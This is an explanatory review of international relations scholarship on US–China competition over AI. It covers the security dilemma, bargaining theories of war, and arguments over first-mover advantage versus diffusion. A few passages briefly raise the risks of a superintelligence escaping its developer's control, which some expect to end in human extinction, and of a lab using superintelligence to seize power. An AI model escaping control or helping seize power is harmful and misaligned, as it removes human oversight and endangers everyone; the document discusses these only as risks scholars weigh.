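# Diplomacy and US–China Competition over AI in International Relations Scholarship

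## Concepts and facts needed to follow the debate

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their competition over the technology is now a subject of its own in international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. Scholars disagree about how AI affects the rivalry and whether the two governments could agree on limits. The rivalry predates the competition over AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, describes how Washington moved during the 2010s from economic engagement with China towards balancing against it, and how the US National Security Strategy of 2017 named China a "strategic competitor". In October 2022 the Biden administration put AI near the centre of the dispute by imposing export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods, software or know-how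 to certain countries or buyers) on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Much of the argument since then uses ideas that scholars developed with the First World War and the Cold War in mind.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states makes and enforces laws for them, not that there is chaos. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but one who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others doubt too.

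Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters. A government cannot bind its successors, so a peaceful neighbour may turn hostile later. Many of the steps a state takes to feel safer also make another state feel less safe and respond in kind. This is called the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer favoured building after considering what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not consider the case in which neither built.

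The security dilemma is less severe when a state can withstand being cheated, because it can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis argued that its severity also depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. If attack is easier and the preparations look alike, peaceful states have to behave like aggressors, a situation Europe came close to before 1914. A state can protect itself without alarming anyone if defence is easier and the preparations look different. Jervis gave submarine-based missiles as an example of a weapon that eases the dilemma. Land-based missiles can destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so each side has to watch the other's numbers, but submarine-based missiles do not threaten the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes.

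Scholars of arms control use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, then under the security dilemma each government can be expected to read the other's civilian AI programme as a military one and speed up its own.

### Power transition

A power transition occurs when a rising state overtakes a leading one in economic or military strength. 9DASHLINE's *The problem is not a power transition*, which disputes whether the idea fits the United States and China, reduces it to two lines crossing on a graph. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski first set out power transition theory in full in 1958. According to the theory, the dangerous period begins when the rising state reaches about 80 per cent of the leader's capacity. In Graham Allison's popular version,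 the "Thucydides trap", the stress of being displaced makes war between a leading power and its challenger likely.

Politicians in Washington have adopted Allison's phrase "Thucydides Trap" more readily than scholars have. Scholars have raised several objections, and He and Heeks list the main ones: Steve Chan and Richard Hanania found flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases, other writers argue that international institutions can allow leadership to change peacefully, and Chan disputes the assumption that the rising state is the one that wants to overturn the order. For AI, the theory predicts that tension will peak as China draws level with the United States, and that Washington will treat a Chinese advance in AI as part of China's broader rise past American power.

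### War as failed bargaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that neither anarchy nor a shift in power is enough to explain a war. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement must exist that both would have preferred to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split that leaves both with more than $30 is better for both. In general, let state A win with probability *p*, and let war cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the stake. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stake or compensate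 each other. An explanation of war has to show what keeps the two sides from settling inside that range. Fearon found two convincing answers.

One obstacle to a peaceful bargain is private information. If each state feels certain of victory and values war at $80, no division of $100 will satisfy both. They cannot resolve the disagreement simply by comparing what they know, because each gains in bargaining by exaggerating its strength. In 1904, Japan's leaders had a better idea than the Russians of how well the Japanese army would fight. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A state in this position needs a costly signal, an act so burdensome that a state with other intentions or abilities would not fake it.

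The other is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit greater power once it has it. This can lead to a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and both value each year at nine-tenths of the one before, so holding it permanently is worth 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 30 per cent chance in any later year, and it would lose 2 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting now is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 to it. Fighting next year would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1, equivalent to 0.1 a year, and the rising state need offer it no more than that from then on. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, less than the 4 from attacking now. The rising state would promise better terms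 to avoid the attack, but nobody can hold it to the promise. In Fearon's notation, attack is rational when δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's loss from fighting (here 2), and δ is the weight on next year (here 0.9).

Fearon was more doubtful that the advantage of striking first explains war. A large advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, because each needs a better peacetime deal to refrain from attacking first. But Fearon noted that even in July 1914, leaders did not think attacking was their best option regardless of how diplomacy turned out.

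*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to AI. It predicts a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, mainly because of the commitment problem. The prediction depends on rivals believing that AI will shift power quickly and substantially, since a slow or modest shift would give the declining state little reason to fight.

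### Three schools of explanation

Scholars of international relations also differ over which causes matter most. Realists start from anarchy and the distribution of power. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, includes the security dilemma and the balance of power among their tools. A realist would expect the United States and China to compete for military advantage from AI, whatever their leaders say. Institutionalists, in the liberal tradition, think that rules and regular consultation let states achieve gains they all want. They would expect the two governments to build at least some common rules on AI, starting with areas where an accident would hurt both.

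Constructivists hold that interests and threats depend on shared ideas and on how people talk. Several of them study securitisation, in which officials present a matter as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Burton argues that talk of AI as an existential threat serves political and commercial purposes, such as funding for military projects. A constructivist would expect the rivalry over AI to intensify or ease depending on how American and Chinese elites describe it.

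A scholar's theoretical school does not reliably indicate whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about US–China relations. In *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, Friedberg (2005) sorted forecasts into six positions and found realists who expected stability and liberals who expected conflict.

### What is unusual about AI

Scholars of arms races have mostly studied weapons that governments ordered and owned. In the United States, private firms build the leading AI systems, and the government neither owns these firms nor decides what they make. It influences them indirectly through procurement, research grants, permits, export controls and the expectations it creates among investors. A theory that treats the United States as a single decision-maker therefore leaves out several of the people who make the decisions.

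AI also has both civilian and military uses. So does nuclear technology, but He and Heeks report the argument that AI applications are far more varied, run through most industries and daily life, and are harder to contain within borders. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and is useful in most sectors. Patricia Kim, writing in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, adds that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and complex infrastructure, whereas AI is more accessible and much harder to monitor. This applies more to using AI than to developing the most advanced systems. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, requires enormous amounts of compute,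 the processing power that specialised chips supply, and the buildings that house those chips are hard to hide.

AI's development is also harder to predict than the battleship's was. The leading labs rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on whether these laws continue to hold; if they do, superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

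### The supply chain

Producing a frontier model takes many steps, and as of late 2026 different countries are strong at different ones. American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia is the largest, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips. Factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, has to work with older lithography machines. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. The United States has more AI data-centre capacity than any other country, while China finds it easier to add electricity than to obtain chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google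 make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail by some months. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that a few countries or companies control them and others cannot easily avoid them.

### Three uncertainties

Two people can agree on all of this and still want opposite policies because they expect different futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, turns these expectations into three questions. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, wrote it with Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government.

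One framework derives eight possible worlds from three questions, each with two answers. The first is whether AI is heading for superintelligence, taken here to include the ability to improve itself, or will remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement, and will eventually reach limits. The second is whether rivals can easily copy leading models. They might catch up quickly by stealing a model's parameters or by distillation, which is training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, but they might fail if the real advantage lies in hardware and experienced people. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or putting its resources into diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, and planning to imitate American breakthroughs once they appear.

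| Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | Policy for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; push export controls to the limit of enforcement; explore mutual restraint |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead without emergency mobilisation; slow down for safety where necessary; give allies secure access |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but put defences against cyber and biological attack first; work with China to keep AI from rogue actors |
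| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences or block others; invest in robotics |
| No | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term; keep export controls; speed up adoption at home and abroad |
| No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; admit partners on chosen terms |
| No | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad; release or license safe models widely; expect less from export controls |
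| No | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment; make American and allied systems the global default |

The same measure can be sensible in one scenario and harmful in another. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls at every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is near, copying is hard and China is racing. If AI is bounded and copying is easy, they think controls may in extreme cases hurt the United States, since China can reproduce the technology anyway and American firms need to sell abroad. Secrecy follows the same pattern. They think a US–China pact to limit development would be fragile if the first country to reach superintelligence might stay ahead for good, because the gain from cheating would be so large. They consider a pact somewhat more feasible if everyone can copy the technology, because both governments would then have to fear terrorists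 and rogue states.

The answers also affect one another, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. American export controls can make it harder for China to catch up. Beijing's decision to race depends on how fast it thinks AI is advancing, and an American superintelligence would probably make China start racing immediately. So a government cannot simply find out which world it is in and then choose a policy. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the likeliest world, test each policy against it, and then prefer policies that would work tolerably well in the other worlds or that a later government could reverse.

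Sullivan and Feldman's framework takes an American perspective. Its definition of success includes sustaining US advantages over China, and none of its axes represents what allies want or what Beijing fears. It is still useful for identifying where people disagree. Ryan Hass, another contributor to the Brookings collection, criticises the export controls that Sullivan defended in office because they assume the United States can set the pace of China's progress. He expects the two countries to stay roughly level for years, with neither gaining a decisive edge, which in Sullivan and Feldman's terms means betting that catching up is easy.

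## The case that the first state to advanced AI gains lasting power

Hass expects neither country to gain a decisive edge, but many people in Washington and in the AI companies think the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will pull ahead of the rest and stay ahead. Political leaders talked this way well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, opens with Vladimir Putin's remark of September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". China's national AI strategy, also from 2017, called the technology a "major strategic opportunity" and proposed to "build China's first mover advantage".

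The claim has a strong and a moderate form. In the strong form, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which includes the phrase "complete world domination". In the moderate form, a lead of months or years is useful while it lasts. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", had something like this in mind in June 2025 when, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he defined winning as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", a goal about market share. Other writers connect the two forms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage".

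### How a small lead could grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements of the strong form and arranges them as a chain of premises. The chain starts with AI systems that can do most or all AI research. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace, and each improvement speeds up the next. If chips or energy become the limit instead, AI might ease that limit too by designing better chips.

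Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, estimates that automated research could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. Aschenbrenner expects this to multiply "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, by at least 100,000. The chapter considers three things that could slow this progress: experiments need scarce compute, some of the work may still need humans, and new ideas may get harder to find. Aschenbrenner thinks none of them is certain to do so.

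Acceleration matters because it can widen the leader's advantage even when its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a follower travels the same path as the leader, one year behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. But suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last, so that the first four take twelve, six, three, and one and a half months. After 22 and a half months, the leader is sixteen times as capable as at the start, while the follower, still one year behind, has not quite doubled once. The leader is then almost nine times as capable as the follower. If progress instead levels off early, the follower catches up.

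Followers can also copy the leader's technology. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks and spying run at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country whose research ran a hundred times faster than normal. That is a fair answer if rivals steal individual inventions, but a much weaker one if they steal the AI that makes the inventions, as Aschenbrenner worries they could, because they could then speed up their own research too.

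### From better AI to power over rivals

The next premise is that a lead in AI brings economic, military and intelligence advantages at the same time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, offers some evidence for this. Frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, the developer that passes one important threshold first will probably be first past many others. The pattern does not show how long other developers would take to follow, and the paper notes that many groups are not far behind.

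In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his military argument on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and early stealth. He argues that if superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. With a very fast take-off, a few months might be enough.

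Aschenbrenner argues that the leader could even disarm a nuclear rival. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Gulf War is not evidence for this, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Many strategists doubt that any lead could make it safe to attack a nuclear power.

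A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone. The Forethought essay examines whether the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without breaking international norms. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Sytsma at RAND, models how a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most tasks humans do) could turn into economic dominance.

The last premise is that the winner can make its position permanent. It could use threats or attacks to force every other AI programme to stop, which would remove the only way a rival could catch up. Amadori and colleagues point out that the whole argument depends on the winner keeping control of its own superintelligence. People who accept the other premises but reject this assumption tend to expect human extinction instead. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winning state would remain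 stable at home.

No country has yet been in the position these premises describe, so the evidence for the strong form is extrapolation and analogy. Some of its best-known advocates also have money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That has not happened, with Chinese developers only months behind in late 2026.

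### Leading sectors and past primacy

Scholars of international relations had an older version of the argument, called leading-sector theory. Modelski and Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, argued that bursts of innovation, bound up with major wars, determine which state leads the world. A leading sector is a new industry that grows very fast on the back of a radical invention. One country dominates it at first and collects monopoly profits, which pay for a navy and other means of reaching across the globe. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, lists the leaders since the fifteenth century:

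| Lead economy | Period | Leading sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1430–1540 | Guinea gold, then Indian pepper |
| Netherlands | 1540–1640 | Baltic and Atlantic trade, then Eastern trade |
| Britain | 1640–1740 | American and Asian trade, especially sugar |
| Britain | 1740–1850 | Cotton and iron, then railways and steam |
| United States | 1850–1973 | Steel, chemicals and electronics, then motor vehicles and aviation |
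| United States (tentative) | 1973 onwards | Information industries |

The Industrial Revolution is the favourite example of advocates of AI leadership. Figures from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) show the scale of the change. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing, and China had a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

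If AI is the next leading sector, the theory supports the moderate form of the claim much better than the strong one. In Thompson's account, each new industry follows an S-shaped curve in which growth is fast and then flattens, and other economies catch up as the technology becomes routine. The leader's innovations also stimulate growth abroad, which erodes its advantage. Thompson says the process does not bring world hegemony, only the leading role in long-distance trade and the politics around it. The path to that role was also violent. Each lead economy has two waves of innovation, and since the 1490s a generation of global war has fallen between them, leaving the leader stronger and its allies and enemies exhausted.

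Some scholars think the theory rests on the wrong mechanism. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, traces the theory to a model of how a single product spreads from its home market to foreign factories. He argues that the advantage from a technology like AI goes to the country that spreads it most widely.

### When being first pays

Horowitz asked what would determine whether AI rewards the first mover. The answer draws on Horowitz's own adoption capacity theory, which predicts how a military innovation will spread based on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The more slowly the innovation spreads to rivals, the longer the first adopter keeps its edge.

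The AI that armed forces need may be much like the AI that companies sell. If so, profit would drive firms in many countries to copy each advance, as it once drove railway building, and armed forces would draw on what those firms know. Horowitz expected this to narrow the military gaps between the United States and China and between other countries. The contest would resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry among half a dozen countries over steel, chemicals and electricity more than the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes.

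The most valuable military uses of AI may instead have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might be an example. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or develop it themselves, and a state that moved early could gain a large advantage. The benefits would go to the great powers, though one could still overtake another. Horowitz thought the leading military was most at risk of being overtaken, because established forces resist changes that threaten their senior branches. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. Japan and the United States changed naval war by using the carrier as a floating airfield.

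Training an advanced system takes a great deal of hardware, but the finished system needs far less to run and can spread like any other software. Today's frontier and open-weight models fit this pattern.

Horowitz focused on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, and discussed AGI only briefly. Horowitz wrote that being first to AGI would matter as an end point only if it locked in economic or military leadership before others could follow, and thought it unlikely that any country would get so far ahead. The focus on narrow systems looks dated after eight years of progress, but a good test of the strong form of the argument is still whether the lead would last longer than the leader needs to make use of it.

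### OpenAI's three pathways

Pruet and colleagues break the general claim into more specific ones, describing three ways AI could change relations between states. They drew on interviews with former officials and other experts, including Horowitz. OpenAI is an interested party, since it sells frontier AI and benefits when governments regard the technology as a source of national power.

- **Deterrence and the projection of force.** AI could speed up military science. The authors imagine that by 2030 it makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would be decades beyond what planners had allowed for, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had made its first deployment. Those submarines deter attack only as long as nobody can find them.
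- **The resources behind national power.** Compute could become a vital resource, as oil did. The authors ask whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make discoveries at a decisively faster rate. They do not know, and they warn that a country could also waste a fortune by backing the wrong kind of AI.
- **Understanding the competitive environment.** AI might work out secrets that nobody has leaked. Some concern people, such as what a cabinet said behind closed doors, and a system might infer them from other evidence. Others concern nature or mathematics, and anyone clever enough can find them. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published the idea.

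According to the paper, a small lead in AI matters much more if abilities improve in sudden jumps than if they grow gradually as developers add resources. Such jumps are plausible in planning. Some moves look good unless a player thinks far enough ahead to see that they lead into a trap. If only one side can plan that far, it can set traps its rival cannot avoid. The paper also describes an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields such as cyber-security and ordinary elsewhere. A leader with spiky AI might be able to break into a rival's networks but not defeat its army.

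Several interviewees thought the bottleneck was elsewhere. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's military effect depends mostly on "the assimilation process". None of the interviewees felt confident predicting the outcome.

### How the technology's course changes the result

Segal argues that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops, and he extends this reasoning to the countries behind the United States and China. If frontier models continue to require huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI can be used to improve AI, the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers could fall too far behind to ever catch up. If not, these countries may find a niche in chips, energy or talent, or gain as much from using AI as others do from inventing it, and the world could become multipolar.

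In Segal's figures, the United States and China led in AI, with the United States far ahead. American developers produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese developers fifteen and European ones three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 per cent.

Segal also describes a future in which companies hold the power. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The leading labs understand their systems better than regulators do, and a lab that reached superintelligence could use it to seize power. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls China's AI companies. The relationship between government and companies is less settled in the United States, where in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic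 a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

### What governments would do

Anyone who accepts the strong form of this argument will put reaching advanced AI first ahead of almost every other goal. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to secure its AI labs against spies at once, build the largest data centres at home and have the labs work with the military and intelligence agencies. He considers this urgent because he believes China can still compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. He expected electric power to limit the largest projects more than chips would, but so far chips have limited China more than power has.

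Aschenbrenner shares Sullivan and Feldman's worry about cheating and calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would gain little. Without a treaty, he argues, safety depends on the size of the lead. A two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, but it would not risk doing so with a two-month lead. Under his plan, once victory was certain, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. This plan faces the commitment problem, since nothing would hold the winner to its promise. Events have not matched Aschenbrenner's forecasts very closely either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the forecasts two years on, finds them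 more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

The moderate form leads to more ordinary policies of research funding, skilled immigration, exports and controls on what rivals can buy. Bill Drexel's report for CNAS, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), falls between the two forms. Drexel expects progress to take years rather than months and makes no claim about world domination, but still calls for "decisive technical superiority" over China. He examines four areas in which AI raises moral questions, and rates the chances of US–China cooperation as negligible on state power over citizens, low on the conduct of war and human genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic accidents. He concludes from this that near-equality would be dangerous, because two evenly matched rivals with no agreed rules would push each other to lower their standards.

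### Whether it matters who leads

China could use nearly all of this reasoning too. These writers say the United States in particular should win because of a further argument about political systems. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that robot forces would never refuse, and that AI surveillance would find dissent before it spread, so a dictatorship could last indefinitely. He claims not to know what the right values are, American or otherwise, and prefers democracy because it leaves room to discover mistakes and correct them.

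Drexel is concerned about the norms that spread with the technology. China has built a large market for AI surveillance and censorship tools and sells them abroad, while the United States has no comparable vision of how AI could strengthen a democracy. The CNAS report proposes that Washington and its partners set up a fund for democratic technology equal to 15 per cent of what Beijing is estimated to spend on authoritarian technology. A later essay, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel 2026), describes a moral contest beneath the military and economic one. Drexel's argument does not depend on the strong form of the case, because a country can shape how others use a technology without dominating them.

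The argument does depend on the leading democracy staying democratic. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, warned in an interview with Gultasli (*Tom Davidson*) that advanced AI could be used to undermine democracy from within. A robot army of the kind Aschenbrenner fears Beijing would command would also obey an American president.

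## The case that spreading AI through the economy matters more than inventing it

Leading-sector theory focuses on which country dominates a new industry first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, instead examines why some states put new technologies to use on a large scale while others with the same inventions did not. Ding argues that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if another country invented it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) separates two abilities often treated as one in discussions of technological power. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, and diffusion capacity is the ability to spread them across the economy.

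The theory concerns economic power. Ding explained this focus in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview recorded in 2023, by saying that a country can convert economic strength into military strength and prestige. Ding defines a great power as a country whose economy is both large and efficient, so a populous but poor country does not qualify.

### Why the gains come late

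A general-purpose technology raises productivity only when combined with other inventions and changes in how people work. Electricity is the standard example. Early factories ran on a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Electric power made a large difference only after owners rearranged their factories so that each machine had its own motor, and after utilities built central generating stations. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) writes that the generator dates from 1871 but that American industry was not widely electrified until decades later.

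Electric vehicles are not a general-purpose technology. Ding says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that AI is changing the electric-vehicle industry, for instance by predicting when parts need maintenance, but electric vehicles are not changing AI. On this view, China's strength in electric cars may transform transport but will do little for the country's long-run growth.

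Researchers can measure diffusion as the time between a technology reaching 1 per cent adoption in an early-adopting sector and 50 per cent in the median industry. Ding told ChinaTalk that this interval has shrunk slightly over time but still lasts decades, often four or five. Part of the delay is social. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, cited the historian Elting Morison's account of the iron trade in 1857, when everything needed to switch to steel was available but the change threatened the customs and ranks that gave ironworkers security. A general-purpose technology requires adjustments like this in almost every industry.

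Ding's theory and leading-sector theory therefore predict different things:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the main gains come | Early, while one country dominates the new industry | Late, after many industries have adapted |
| Where they come from | A few fast-growing industries | Productivity growth across most of the economy |
| What the leader does well | Produces breakthroughs and keeps them from rivals | Adopts a technology that several countries have |
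| Institutions that help | Elite research centres with close ties to key industries | Broad technical education and engineering associations |

### The supply of ordinary engineers

Countries with access to the same technology adopt it at different speeds. Ding attributes the difference mainly to skill infrastructure, his term for the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to work with the technology. These systems also spread information between the technology's makers and the industries that might use it, so that each can adapt to the other. Mechanisation, electrification and the computer each gave rise to a new engineering discipline.

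For AI, the relevant person can adapt an existing model with specialised data and make it work in a particular factory or hospital, even though they could not train a frontier model. Ding wants the United States to train more such people in community colleges, give ordinary universities and small firms better access to compute, and perhaps offer small firms vouchers to learn new techniques from leading firms.

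Teddy Collins, the interview's co-host and a former DeepMind employee, objected that technical skill differs from the willingness to rebuild a workplace around a new technology. Ding agreed that both matter but preferred to study skills, because vested interests are hard to measure and vary by industry. That choice is reasonable, but Ding could mistake the effects of management or regulation for the effects of training.

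### Four historical comparisons

Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands in the Industrial Revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanised production through many trades. Cotton output surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, and histories of the period often feature it, but according to Wellisz, textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in British productivity and income per head. Ding gives more weight to Britain's high average technical literacy than to famous inventors such as James Watt. Mechanics' institutes helped to raise that literacy by holding evening lectures.

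**The United States and Germany.** The United States overtook Britain in productivity, although leading-sector accounts treat Germany, which led in chemicals between about 1870 and 1914, as Britain's main challenger. Ding attributes the American rise in productivity to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Other countries had better research centres, but American land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering across the country. In Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarise Ding as arguing that even in chemicals, the Americans gained more by applying basic processes in many industries than the Germans did from their star scientists.

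*The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), a separate article by Ding, compares the United States with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did very well on the usual measures of science, such as research spending and the number of doctorates, and it launched Sputnik. But in a 1969 report, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union lacked the quick, organic processes by which new techniques spread in a market economy. It never computerised on a large scale, and its productivity stagnated.

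**The United States and Japan.** In the 1980s Japanese firms took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake them, and in one poll at the end of the decade more respondents worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan's total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, reached about 90 per cent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Its productivity growth kept pace with America's in the sectors that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. Ding connects this to a shortage of software engineers, because Japan built centres of excellence at some universities but trained too few people elsewhere and admitted few from abroad.

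Japan is the best evidence for the theory, because it had the leading sectors and still did not become the economic leader. In the other cases, a sceptic could say that a country strong in the leading sectors was also strong at spreading technology. Wei and Solingen similarly see value in studying a transition that failed to happen. However, Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation, and these policies would have slowed growth no matter how many programmers Japan had trained.

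Ding also tested part of the theory statistically, comparing software-engineering skill infrastructure with computerisation across a wider group of countries. Daniel Drezner, an otherwise critical reviewer, thinks the book's quantitative and historical evidence supports its thesis. The statistical test concerns whether training leads to adoption, while the claim that adoption leads to leadership among great powers still rests on a handful of historical cases.

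### China's diffusion deficit

Ding argues that observers overrate China for the same reason they once overrated the Soviet Union. He sorted the indicators in global science and technology indexes into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. The innovation measures included research spending by a country's top three firms and the standing of its top three universities, while the diffusion measures included cloud computing, the spread of information technology, and links between universities and companies. Ding told ChinaTalk that China's average world ranking was about 30 places lower on the diffusion indicators than on the innovation indicators.

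For AI, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at one of the three top AI conferences, and found about 400 in the United States and about 100 in China. This count is an imperfect measure of ordinary engineering education, because a college can teach people to install and adapt AI systems without employing anyone who publishes at those conferences. It also doesn't measure how many students each university trains. Both findings date from 2023 or earlier, before much of the recent progress of Chinese open-weight models.

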